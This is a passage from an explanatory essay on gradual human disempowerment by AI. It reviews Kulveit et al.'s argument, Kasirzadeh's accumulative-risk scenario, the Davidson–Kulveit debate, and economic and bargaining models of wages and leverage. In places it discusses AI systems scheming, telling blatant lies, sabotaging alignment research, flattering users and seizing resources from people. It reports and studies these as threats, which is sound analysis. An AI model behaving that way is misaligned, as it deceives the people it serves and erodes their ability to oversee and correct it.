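2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways, explicitly through deliberate acts such as voting, and implicitly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
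4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others.
6. If they all become misaligned together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most original part of the argument. Suppose a minister wants to suppress a peaceful protest. Voters may remove her at the next election, which is explicit alignment. She also needs police officers, clerks and drivers to carry out the order, and some of them have friends in the crowd. Her need for their help restrains her even if no law does, which is implicit alignment. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, people easily overlook implicit alignment because they have never lived without it.

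A police force of obedient robots would remove that restraint. The protesters would be worse off because the robots would be perfectly intent-aligned with the minister. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* treats the paper as further support for Christiano's "whimper" scenario. The outcomes are alike, but nobody in this example has made a mistake in training.

### The economy, culture and the state

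The economy serves people now because it depends on them as both workers and customers. A company has to pay its staff enough to keep them, and staff spend their wages on what they want, so other companies make those things. But companies have an incentive to replace workers with software, which costs little to copy and can run all night, because a company that uses it can undercut one that doesn't. Replacement may begin before the machines are ready, since people who expect a machine to take over a job have little reason to spend years training for it.

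People could become richer while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose an economy of £100 billion grows by 20% a year, and the £60 billion that goes to ordinary people grows by 3%. After 20 years they have £108 billion, nearly twice as much, in an economy of £3,834 billion. Their spending used to direct 60% of production and now directs less than 3%. The rest would still have legal owners, so whether people keep control depends on how many owners there are and whether they really decide how to use it. If only a few of them do, power becomes concentrated.

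Culture depends on people to create ideas and pass them on, so an idea that destroys its carriers usually spreads poorly. The Shakers, a celibate American religious movement, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. AI systems can write songs and news at almost no cost, adapt them to each listener, and serve as endlessly patient companions. They can also pass ideas to each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that ideas could then spread without having to be good for people, or even understandable to them.

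*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the whole process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the claim that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed elections, which is much less certain than the paper suggests. During the 2020 American election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one, and found no significant change in how polarised they were. The experiment couldn't detect slower effects on a whole society, but it is evidence against a large and rapid effect on individuals.

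States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and they need enough consent to avoid a revolt. Automated administration is cheaper, and a government that fears its neighbours will want the best automated army it can get. Surveillance can make revolt less likely even without consent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, summarises the feared result as an effective techno-bureaucratic state without democratic participation.

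For each of the three systems, *Gradual Disempowerment* separates relative from absolute disempowerment:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, but machines and the firms that use them decide what the economy produces | People can't afford food, land or energy because machines outbid them |
| Culture | People enjoy art and news that they have little part in making | Ideas spread that harm people or that people can't understand |
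| State | People receive good services but have little say in the laws | The state treats people as a cost or a threat and stops protecting them |

### Why one system may not correct another

When an economy harms people, they usually turn to the state. When a state harms them, they can protest or appeal to public opinion. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives three reasons why these remedies may stop working.

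The same technology weakens people's influence over all three systems at about the same time. A government that has replaced its own officials with machines is poorly placed to protect workers from replacement. People can also use power in one system to gain power in the others. Rich companies already pay for lobbying and advertising, and AI could make both more effective. Finally, when people use one system to control another, they rely more heavily on the first, even though they may be losing influence over it too.

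The last reason applies to the most popular answer to mass unemployment, which is to tax AI companies and give the money to citizens.

### A country that lives on AI taxes

Take a country with 20 million adults, where AI has replaced most workers. The government taxes the five largest AI companies, pays every adult £20,000 a year and keeps public services running. All the numbers here are invented:

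| | Before AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | £400 billion | £800 billion |
| From people's work, and what they buy with their wages | £320 billion (80%) | £40 billion (5%) |
| From the five AI companies | None | £760 billion (95%) |
| Revenue lost if every worker strikes for a month | Up to £27 billion | Up to £3 billion |
| Revenue lost if one AI company leaves | None | £152 billion a year |

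The policy works at first, because people have money and shops still compete to sell them what they want. But employers used to pay people because they needed their work. Now the size of everyone's income is a political decision, so the state has to keep the economy aligned with people, which the market used to do.

The state has new reasons to please the companies. Suppose a neighbouring country offers them a tax bill 10% lower, and any of the five can threaten to move there. Matching the offer costs £76 billion, and if the government takes this out of the payments, each adult's payment falls by £3,800 to £16,200. Citizens can still vote against the cut, but they can no longer threaten to stop working.

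Culture affects how people vote. Most people in this country ask an assistant about politics, and the five companies make the assistants. An assistant could correctly explain that if the country refuses to cut the tax, it may lose a company and have to reduce the payments by even more. After a few such elections, voters may see the payment as a gift that depends on the companies' goodwill. Each machine has obeyed. The companies' machines looked for lower taxes, the minister's machine balanced the budget, and the assistants answered questions honestly.

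If goods keep getting cheaper, people might live very well on payments of £16,200, and their disempowerment would be only relative. It would become absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy faster than the payments rose, as Hans Moravec expected robot industries to do.

The example proves less than it may seem to. Most pensioners in rich countries don't work either and couldn't stage an effective strike, but governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. So explicit alignment, in this case through voting, can sometimes protect people who have no work to withhold. However, these pensioners live in states that still depend on their children's work, and nobody has yet seen how elections fare when almost every voter lives on state payments.

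*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts much of this worry and proposes taxing the use of AI models. It compares a country that gets its income from AI with states that live on oil, and concludes that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. Acting early could secure a generous law. But the tax would itself create the kind of income that lets a government neglect its citizens, so people would need some way to stop a later government from changing the law.

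### What the argument assumes

Kulveit and colleagues support some steps of their argument better than others. They give good reasons to believe that economies and states serve people partly because they need them, and they have ample precedent for the claim that economic power affects politics and culture. The third claim, that people's influence falls as dependence on them falls, is plausible almost by definition for implicit alignment but less obvious for voting, as the pensioners show.

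Other steps in the argument are assumptions. One is that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including supervising AI. Another is that people who own obedient machines will fail to use them to protect their position. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this and argues that the convincing versions of the story depend on misaligned machines or on a few people gaining power over the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the claim that the loss of control would be permanent also needs its own argument.

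The most important assumption is that competition outweighs people's wish to keep control. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on it in its arguments about firms, states and attempts to use one system against another. People may dislike what is happening, but those who hold back lose to competitors who don't. The paper explains why this pressure exists, but not why it must be stronger than every force against it.

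How quickly people could lose control depends largely on how much growth companies give up by keeping people in charge. Suppose half the companies in an economy keep people in charge and grow by 7% a year, while the other half automate everything and grow by 10%. After 30 years, the companies with people in charge still have 30% of the combined total. If the automated companies grow by 20% a year, that share falls to 3%. People would have decades to respond in the first case, but might soon lose their influence in the second.

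Governments can also impose the cost on everyone. A law that requires a person to approve every large loan puts no domestic bank at a disadvantage, because all of them must obey it. A large economy can even refuse a profitable technology for a long time, as Europe has refused most engineered crops, but Europe didn't need those crops to defend itself. The assumption is most convincing for defence, because a country that refused automated weapons, or the industry to build them, would take a much greater risk.

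### Harms that add up to collapse

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another gradual route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which readers often group with *Gradual Disempowerment*. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She objects to the usual view, which she finds in the philosopher Toby Ord's work, that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event.

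She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have considered a basic income, but companies have resisted the taxes that would fund it, so people in this scenario are worse off than those in the country that lives on AI taxes.

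Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't coordinate because their citizens no longer trust them or each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms would have destroyed civilisation on its own, but together they have left it unable to recover.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes gradual loss of control from a takeover by a superintelligence in three ways. It starts with many AI systems instead of one, spreads through particular parts of society before it reaches the whole, and builds up through interactions between separate failures. She therefore thinks that researchers who study present harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, may be working on the same problem as those who study human extinction.

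One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and mentions how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be irreversible. Irreversibility is the part of her hypothesis that most needs support. She also admits that there are no validated models yet of how such harms interact, and calls for simulations to test the idea.

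Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles Christiano's "bang" more than his "whimper". Both end in a chain of failures after a shock, although Christiano's leaves powerful influence-seeking machines behind and hers leaves ruins. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, nothing has to break for people to stop mattering to how society runs. The power stays on and the shops are full. That change would be hard to date, unlike Kasirzadeh's catastrophe, which a historian could date to the night of the blackout.

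The remedies differ for the same reason. Spare power stations and better computer security would make Kasirzadeh's collapse less likely, but they would not help people whose government no longer needs them. Some safeguards against collapse might make displacement worse. An automated system that repairs the grid in seconds protects well against blackouts, but it also means society needs engineers for one fewer job.

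### Remedies without a plan

Kasirzadeh proposes different regulators for the two kinds of catastrophe. International bodies would control the development of the most advanced AI, much as they try to control nuclear weapons. A network of specialised agencies would watch for accumulating harms and share what they found. Critch would reduce competitive pressure, though he says people still have to work out how much of it is tolerable.

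*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring how much influence people still have, and suggests three kinds of remedy. Governments could limit machines' influence by requiring people to make critical decisions, barring AI systems from owning property, or taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They could strengthen people's influence with faster and more representative democratic procedures, rules that keep law and science understandable, and AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed. Finally, researchers could study how to keep a whole civilisation aligned, which today's work on individual models doesn't address.

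Each remedy has a difficulty that follows from the argument. A rule that keeps people in charge usually sacrifices something valuable, and the more it sacrifices, the more a company or country gains by evading it. Countries would therefore have to agree on the limits, which is hardest where they fear each other most. Delegates would avoid this sacrifice because they could compete. But someone whose delegate reads the laws, casts her votes and tells her how well it went is in much the same position as Christiano's investors, unless she can check independently.

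The paper admits that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also reports disagreement about how serious the risk is and uncertainty about what anyone could do. It still recommends that more people work on the question, starting with whether the risk is real.

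## The view that people with aligned machines would keep control

People who own obedient machines can order them to protect their owners' position. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, therefore doubts that gradual disempowerment is a danger separate from misalignment and power concentration. He explained why in rough notes after spending a couple of days on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Other critics raised similar objections on online forums, where Jan Kulveit and his co-authors answered many of them.

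The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls a machine aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could lose control even if every machine were aligned in this sense. He accepts that his argument would fail if "aligned" meant that machines carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson accepts the weaker definition and still thinks people would keep control.

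### Income without wages

If machines did all the work, nobody would earn wages, but somebody would still receive the income. Davidson expects it to go to the owners of capital, who are people, and he expects capable machines to invest it well for them. Suppose ten people have a total income of £1 million a year, of which £600,000 is wages that they share equally. Automation then triples the total and ends wages, while everyone keeps the same share of the capital:

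| | Yearly income before | Yearly income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One rich owner, with 70% of the capital | £340,000 | £2,100,000 |
| Five people with 6% each | £84,000 each | £180,000 each |
| Four people with none | £60,000 each | Nothing |

People as a group still receive all the income, but the rich owner's share has risen from 34% to 70%. A 20% tax on all income, shared equally, would pay each of the ten people £60,000, restoring the poorest four to their previous income. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, call it "capital dominance" when owners receive all national income. They too favour a tax-funded basic income.

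The shares would probably not stay fixed. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that workers have so far benefited when the rich accumulate capital, because tools are worth little without workers to use them. Once machines can use the tools, owners no longer need the workers. They expect inequality to keep growing in favour of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors and their descendants.

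Kulveit doubts that ordinary people could protect themselves by buying index funds, which hold a small piece of every large listed company, because it is hard to own a share of an economy while technology is transforming it. One of his co-authors adds that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with Trammell, also covers how private returns are already concentrating wealth. Savers can sometimes invest later. In 2026 the indices that several of the largest pension funds follow were due to include SpaceX, which owns xAI, but its controlling shareholder leaves the others with very little say. A critic replied that rules against investing would restrict machines at least as much as people. If so, the rules favour a small group of human insiders, as Davidson argues.

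Kulveit's other reply is that both property and taxes depend on the state. Davidson objects that this has always been true. But as the co-author points out, a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Davidson suggests that the state could use AI taxes to give everyone capital, with a law that lets them spend only the returns. People would then not depend on each year's budget, but they would still depend on later governments not to change the law.

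Even a secure income may not bring control. Kulveit gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors were collecting customs by about the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say over how the money was spent. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to the revenue.

Machines might also earn money themselves. Davidson expects their wages to fall to the cost of running them, because developers can always make more machines. They would then have nothing to save. If they did earn more, governments could tax that income at over 50%. The co-author replies that some companies build up lasting profits despite competition, and that machines, like companies, could avoid tax by disguising their consumption as business expenses.

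### What people with money would want

Machines may one day write most of the songs and news, but Davidson argues that people with money would still decide which of them succeed. Some people would become addicted to things that are bad for them, but they would visibly do worse and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. If machines make nearly all the culture, they also shape what people are willing to pay for. He claims that people running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though he is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answers that people will own the machines that make the culture, whereas Musk doesn't own the accounts that influence him. Ownership would help only if the owners cared about the culture's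 effects. Plenty of people already produce clickbait for money, and the shareholders of a clickbait company could give an obedient machine the same job.

A forum commenter suggests a better reason for optimism. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, whose ideas threatened it, partly because nobody on its own side was as witty. If wit became easy to produce, every side could have equally entertaining writers. A group that ran only 1% of the machines might then be able to compete for attention with the group that ran the other 99%, and people could choose the message they preferred. This assumes that people prefer messages that are good for them, and the popularity of clickbait is some reason to doubt that.

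### Leaders with truthful advisers

Davidson's argument is strongest for the people at the top. He accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power too. There are only a few dozen of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and each could ask a truthful machine whether they will lose their position on the current course. If the answer were yes, they would have strong reason to agree to change course.

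Kulveit replies that presidents and chief executives have less control than they appear to. They serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them, and those who stop doing so tend to lose their jobs. He expects a government's machines to be aligned with the government as an institution, in which case the people who run it would gradually be left to approve whatever the machines proposed. If the machines were instead aligned with the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the machines' goals, and why machines that served the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people.

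Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show how formal power can become empty. A critic points out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later British monarchs gave up what remained with these examples in mind. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as an example of a painless, gradual loss of power. But the monarchy still illustrates empty formal power, because monarchs have kept the legal right to refuse a bill and none has used it since 1708.

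Leaders may also ignore good advice. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which a machine that serves unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. As president of Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have advised against them, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Kulveit adds that a machine might not be free to give good advice. Asked how to reform a government that is drifting out of human control, it might reply that its rules forbid it to help destabilise the state, and offer mental health tips.

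But Chávez stayed in power until he died in 2013, so his case is stronger evidence that leaders ignore advice about the public good than that they would ignore a warning about losing power themselves. One of Kulveit's co-authors describes how even a selfish leader might accept that loss, by making a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let the machines have everything afterwards. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same to keep up.

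### Power for a few

Even if Davidson is right, most people could lose control of their society. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a few people with fully aligned general AI would have an unparalleled concentration of power. They could take control of humanity however they preferred, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power.

Davidson thinks owners and officials might not even have to seize power. They could let competition continue until nobody else had any influence. For a citizen, this would feel much like gradual disempowerment, but somebody could still change course, so the remedies would include wider ownership and limits on what leaders may do with machines.

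Davidson thinks everyone could lose control even if developers have solved alignment. He guesses, without a model, that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. Even if he is right, the risk might deserve attention, since it would be 2% if each of those risks were 20%. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the opposite view, that disempowerment is the default even if developers align AI with its users, and that people would be unlikely to survive it for long. The two forecasts differ mainly in how much people would have to give up because of competition.

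### The price of staying in charge

One of Kulveit's co-authors uses an example of two teams of people and machines to illustrate the pressure to compete. The people in team A tell their machines to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B give the same instruction but add that they must remain in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the co-author expects that to be team A, and expects its people to no longer be in charge.

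A critic replies that the extra condition may cost almost nothing. Team B's machines can run every meeting and factory just as team A's do, as long as people decide in the end what to do with the winnings. To estimate the cost, the critic supposes that team B starts anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead, with every lead in that range equally likely:

- If alignment is already solved, team B loses hardly any time and wins about half the races.
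- If it isn't, team B spends a month on it and has an even chance of success. It now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a chance of 2/6, and its people stay in charge in half of those cases. The chance of both is 1/6.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends on whether aligning machines puts people at a disadvantage once or repeatedly. The co-author expects the disadvantage to persist, because a careful team needs to know that its machines are aligned. Checking this properly may take a lot of resources, and a team that releases any machine that seems aligned will get ahead. A proof of intent alignment that required few resources would remove most of that disadvantage.

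Keeping people alive and comfortable also uses resources. The critic estimates that feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output. Another commenter replies that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's output. If the economy grew a hundredfold, that would be only 1% of output, but during the transition a company or country that spent nothing on people might gain an important lead.

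### Whether machines could stay slightly misaligned

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most plausible if machines do not seek power but still fail to serve people fully. He doubts that machines would stay that way for long. Developers could have millions of machines work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the machines were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would help to align the next one better. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work, which would be the familiar danger of machines that seek power. Or they might not care about the work, in which case people would probably notice, because the machines would have no reason to hide their lack of progress.

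Kulveit is less confident that improvement would lead anywhere good. People's values conflict, and he thinks that refining them repeatedly could lead almost anywhere. Suppose a man wants to save money and also wants to gamble. A machine could help him become a contented saver or a contented gambler, and he might approve of each step either way. Davidson admits that alignment may get harder as machines become more capable and do more complicated things, in which case the extra researchers might never catch up.

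Another critic thinks people should be able to keep control if developers can stop machines from telling blatant lies, no powerful society gives machines strong property rights before it can trust them, and nobody has reason to fight a war that might destroy humanity. The critic gives a 20% chance that machines able to replace people will scheme against them, and a 10% chance that they will tell blatant lies even if they don't scheme. On those rough guesses, the first condition has a 28% chance of failing.

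### Davidson's case for the other side

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he rejects. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Machines that spend some of their time on pointless projects of their own are more competitive, so people use them and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Some say machines have a right to their projects. Others stop caring what happens in 20 years, or come to think machines should succeed humanity.

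People who warn against this use fewer machines and start fewer companies, so they have less and less influence. Everyone else takes the warnings as insults. Developers stop selling models that give accurate answers about where society is heading, because those answers make the developers look bad. Too many executives and officials are involved for them to agree easily, and none of them expects to die, so they have no urgent reason to try. Eventually anyone who wants to compete must use machines that put more than 99% of their effort into their own goals.

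In this version the machines are misaligned. Davidson then supposes instead that developers know how to align machines fully, but customers prefer machines that flatter them and companies sell those. The companies come to believe their own advertising, so even the companies' owners no longer have a truthful adviser. A minority with better machines could protect its own wealth but would lose every vote about the future.

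Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doesn't consider it a major threat. Employees at AI companies would want truthful models for their own use, and models that have to be truthful where people can check them may be truthful elsewhere too. The second reason is weaker, because a model can learn to be accurate about code and still flatter its user about politics.

### When handing over decisions increases control

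*Gradual Disempowerment* treats the transfer of decisions to machines largely as a loss. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to aligned machines could be a grave mistake. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge of everything to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If machines are more capable than people and aligned with them, people may get more of what they want by letting the machines decide.

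Chin and colleagues' definition of control partly supports him. On their view, people can remain in control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, a transport minister who lets a machine set the timetable gives up thousands of small decisions, but if the trains now run on time, as she wanted, she has more control over the railway than before.

Chin and colleagues also require that she can change her goals, and that somebody or something detects what is happening, decides what to do and acts on it. Suppose the machine also measures the delays, writes her reports and drafts her replies to passengers. If it is aligned, this may go well for years. But if she later wants cheaper trains instead of faster ones, she must be able to give that order and check whether the machine has followed it.

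Kulveit responds by asking whom the machines are aligned with. A machine that helps the minister get her way could make it harder for passengers to get what they want. Davidson suggests giving everyone a machine to represent their political interests. This would solve the problem if the passengers' machines were as capable as the minister's and she had to listen to them.

### What still divides the two sides

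Davidson expects owners and officials to gain power over everyone else. Kulveit expects even them to end up with little real power, approving whatever the machines propose. Their forecasts differ because Davidson expects wealth and formal office to keep giving people power even if they contribute nothing else, while Kulveit expects real power to move to the people or machines that do the work.

They also interpret current trends differently. One co-author sees the race between AI companies as an early case of disempowerment, since each company takes risks that it would prefer everyone to avoid. Critics could reply that this lack of control isn't new, since even a large majority of citizens can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre. The forum commenter who raises this reply calls it reasonable but rejects it. To settle this, researchers would have to measure whether people's influence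 has fallen, and whether AI is the reason.

Finally, Davidson thinks a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and fix it, with the help of capable machines. He would therefore leave most of the work on gradual loss of control until later and concentrate now on takeovers and coups, which could be over before anyone had time to respond. Kulveit and his co-authors think that by the time people understood the gradual problem, they would have less power to act on it.

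## Whether people keep bargaining power when machines no longer need them

Workers can strike, customers can leave and soldiers can refuse to fire, but these threats give people leverage only while somebody needs what they supply. Some writers hope that trade or law would protect everyone, even from machines that are better than people at every task.

### Work for people who are worse at everything

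Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can spend an hour either writing ten letters for a bank or doing drug research worth £1,000. Each letter it writes means £100 less research. A clerk who takes an hour to write one letter can therefore charge almost £100 for it, and the machine's owner still gains by hiring her.

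The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that this could keep most people in well-paid work, because the supply of AI is limited and its owners will save it for the most valuable tasks. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that Smith allows an exception. If energy can be turned into more computing power, it might be profitable to starve people in order to run more AI. The clerk needs land to grow her food, and a data centre might be able to pay more for that land than she can.

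Her wage also depends on machine time staying scarce. If there are so many machines that another hour of research adds only £10, then a letter from a machine costs £1, and she can't charge more than that. Comparative advantage lets her gain from trade, but she may not earn enough to live on.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which machines can do all economically valuable work. In the model, a worker's wage converges to the value of what the computing power needed to replace that worker could produce if used elsewhere. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect the model to the old question of whether people would bother to trade with ants.

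According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), total wages in this model end up at least as high as they were before general AI, but their share of the economy approaches zero. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo also thinks much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough. That would preserve jobs, but a strike by people whose work hardly affects growth would pose little threat.

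Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion* that these predictions concern a world with abundant computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about $10^{22}$ operations per second. If matching a human brain takes $10^{15}$, a common but very uncertain estimate, that capacity would equal only ten million people. The paper also finds that if automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing power, people could keep doing them for a long time and retain a real share of income.

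### When wages collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is less reassuring about wages. Its model divides work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below some level of difficulty, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, so one kind can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

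The table applies their equations to two economies with different amounts of capital, which includes machines. A wage of 1 is what workers earn if nothing is automated. The amounts of capital are invented, and the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 9 units of capital per worker | Wage with 99 units |
|---|---|---|
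| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 30.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines do their tasks cheaply and workers become scarce for the remaining tasks. As fewer tasks need people, the shortage eases. With $K$ units of capital per worker, it ends when machines can do a share $K/(K+1)$ of all tasks, which is 90% in the first economy and 99% in the second. From then on, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment adds capital compared with how fast automation spreads.

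Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse under any of these conditions:

- There is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, and machines reach it.
- There is no limit, but too few very difficult tasks remain.
- Automation outpaces investment. In this case wages can recover once investment catches up.

If enough difficult tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. Society could also reserve jobs such as priest and judge for people, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

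We can't tell from the model which of these conditions will hold, because nobody has measured how difficult human tasks are for machines. But the model shows that rising wages are poor evidence that workers are safe. In the first economy, a worker whose pay had more than quadrupled would be close to losing most of it.

### Promises that the law enforces

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether everyone accepts the same law than about whether machines share their values. People could then live on income from what they own, much as pensioners do. This version of the capital-ownership argument works only as long as the machines continue to respect property.

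The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts and own property, so that machines and people could trade repeatedly and both would lose if the trade stopped. In a later paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), they and Yonathan Arbel describe a company that people own and AI systems run. They argue that such a company would avoid breaking the law even if the systems running it didn't care about the law, because if it harmed someone, a court could take money it needed for computing power. Without computing power, it couldn't pursue any goal.

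This is a sensible way to govern machines that courts can still punish. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable machines, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and may not risk anything by turning on them. Mohseni adds that for the law to restrain such machines, something would have to enforce it. If the enforcer were another machine, people would have to ask whether it was aligned.

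A party that is becoming more powerful also has trouble making promises that others believe. Suppose machines offer people generous terms for the next century. If people expect the machines to be strong enough to break the agreement in ten years, they may prefer to halt AI development now, even though both sides would do better if the agreement were kept. Mohseni therefore recommends creating ways to bind machines to future terms before people lose the ability to halt the transition.

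### What a stronger partner would agree to

Trade can make people worse off than if they had never met their trading partner. For example, a village might live on the fish from a lake until a factory arrives that can outbid the villagers for the water. The factory offers them jobs that pay less than fishing did. The villagers accept because the factory will take the water whether they agree or not, and refusing would leave them even worse off.

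Mohseni builds a model around this difference. People and machines divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. People receive a share $x$, and the machines keep the rest. The model treats the machines as having goals, but claims nothing about what goes on inside them. It includes:

- **Human productivity**, $s$, which is how much people get out of a given amount of resources. It was 1 before AI.
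- **The working share**, $\bar{x}$, which human workers and institutions need in order to function.
- **Independence**, $\theta$, which is the fraction of their full productivity that machines keep if people receive less than the working share. It is 0 if machines depend on people completely and 1 if they don't need them.
- **Alignment**, $\alpha$, which is how much weight machines give to people's welfare compared with their own goals. This means care for people in general, not obedience to an owner.

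People's welfare is $1 - e^{-sx}$, where $sx$ is their share of resources multiplied by how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, they had all the resources, and $s$ and $x$ were both 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people are just as well off with a tenth of them. But if their institutions need three tenths to function, a tenth is not enough to sustain those institutions.

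Machines that don't care about people will share resources only if this increases their own output. If they leave people 0.3, they can use the other 0.7 at full productivity. If they take everything, they produce only $\theta$:

| Machines' independence | Output if they take everything | Output if they leave people 0.3 | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
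| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | No |

Trade alone can therefore benefit both sides only while independence is below 0.7. In general, if $x_h$ is the share that makes people as well off as before, the condition is

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

How capable the machines are doesn't matter here, because machines a million times as capable would produce a million times as much in both columns. Mohseni therefore suggests monitoring how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as what it can do.

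People may end up worse off even when both sides could gain. Suppose people's institutions need 5% of the resources. If the machines have all the bargaining power, they will offer people only that, half of what people need to live as they did before. People will accept if a conflict would leave them even worse off. This can happen even if the machines depend on people completely.

People may also undercut each other. If ten towns can supply the same electricity, the machines can use each town's offer to push down the others' until none earns more than it would without a deal. A small group that controlled the entire supply of chips could bargain for much more. A few people may therefore keep their bargaining power over machines the longest, and everyone else would depend on how those few treated them.

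Once machines are fully independent, people's only remaining leverage is their ability to cause damage. In the example, they can use threats to keep their old standard of living only if they could destroy more than a tenth of the machines' output. Suppose they could destroy a fifth of it today. If output grew tenfold and their ability to do damage stayed the same, they could destroy only a fiftieth.

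Some very unequal partnerships in nature last. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. But the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired a way to do without them. Mohseni also discusses domesticated animals, which survive because people control their breeding, a fate that partnership with machines is supposed to spare us. These examples illustrate how dependence can end, but we can't infer from them whether machines will stop needing people. Mohseni assumes they will, which might be false if new tasks for people keep appearing.

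### How much machines would have to care

If machines no longer need people and have nothing to fear from them, people will keep their old standard of living only if the machines care about them. Mohseni calculates how much. Suppose the machines have all the bargaining power. Let $\kappa$ be their capability, meaning how much of their goal they achieve with one unit of resources. They will leave people more than $x_h$ only if the benefit to people of a little more, weighted by $\alpha$, exceeds the cost to the machines' own goal, weighted by $1 - \alpha$. With the welfare formula above, this requires

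$$\alpha > \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + s/e}.$$

| Machines' capability | Alignment needed if human productivity stays at 10 | Alignment needed if human productivity grows as fast as capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
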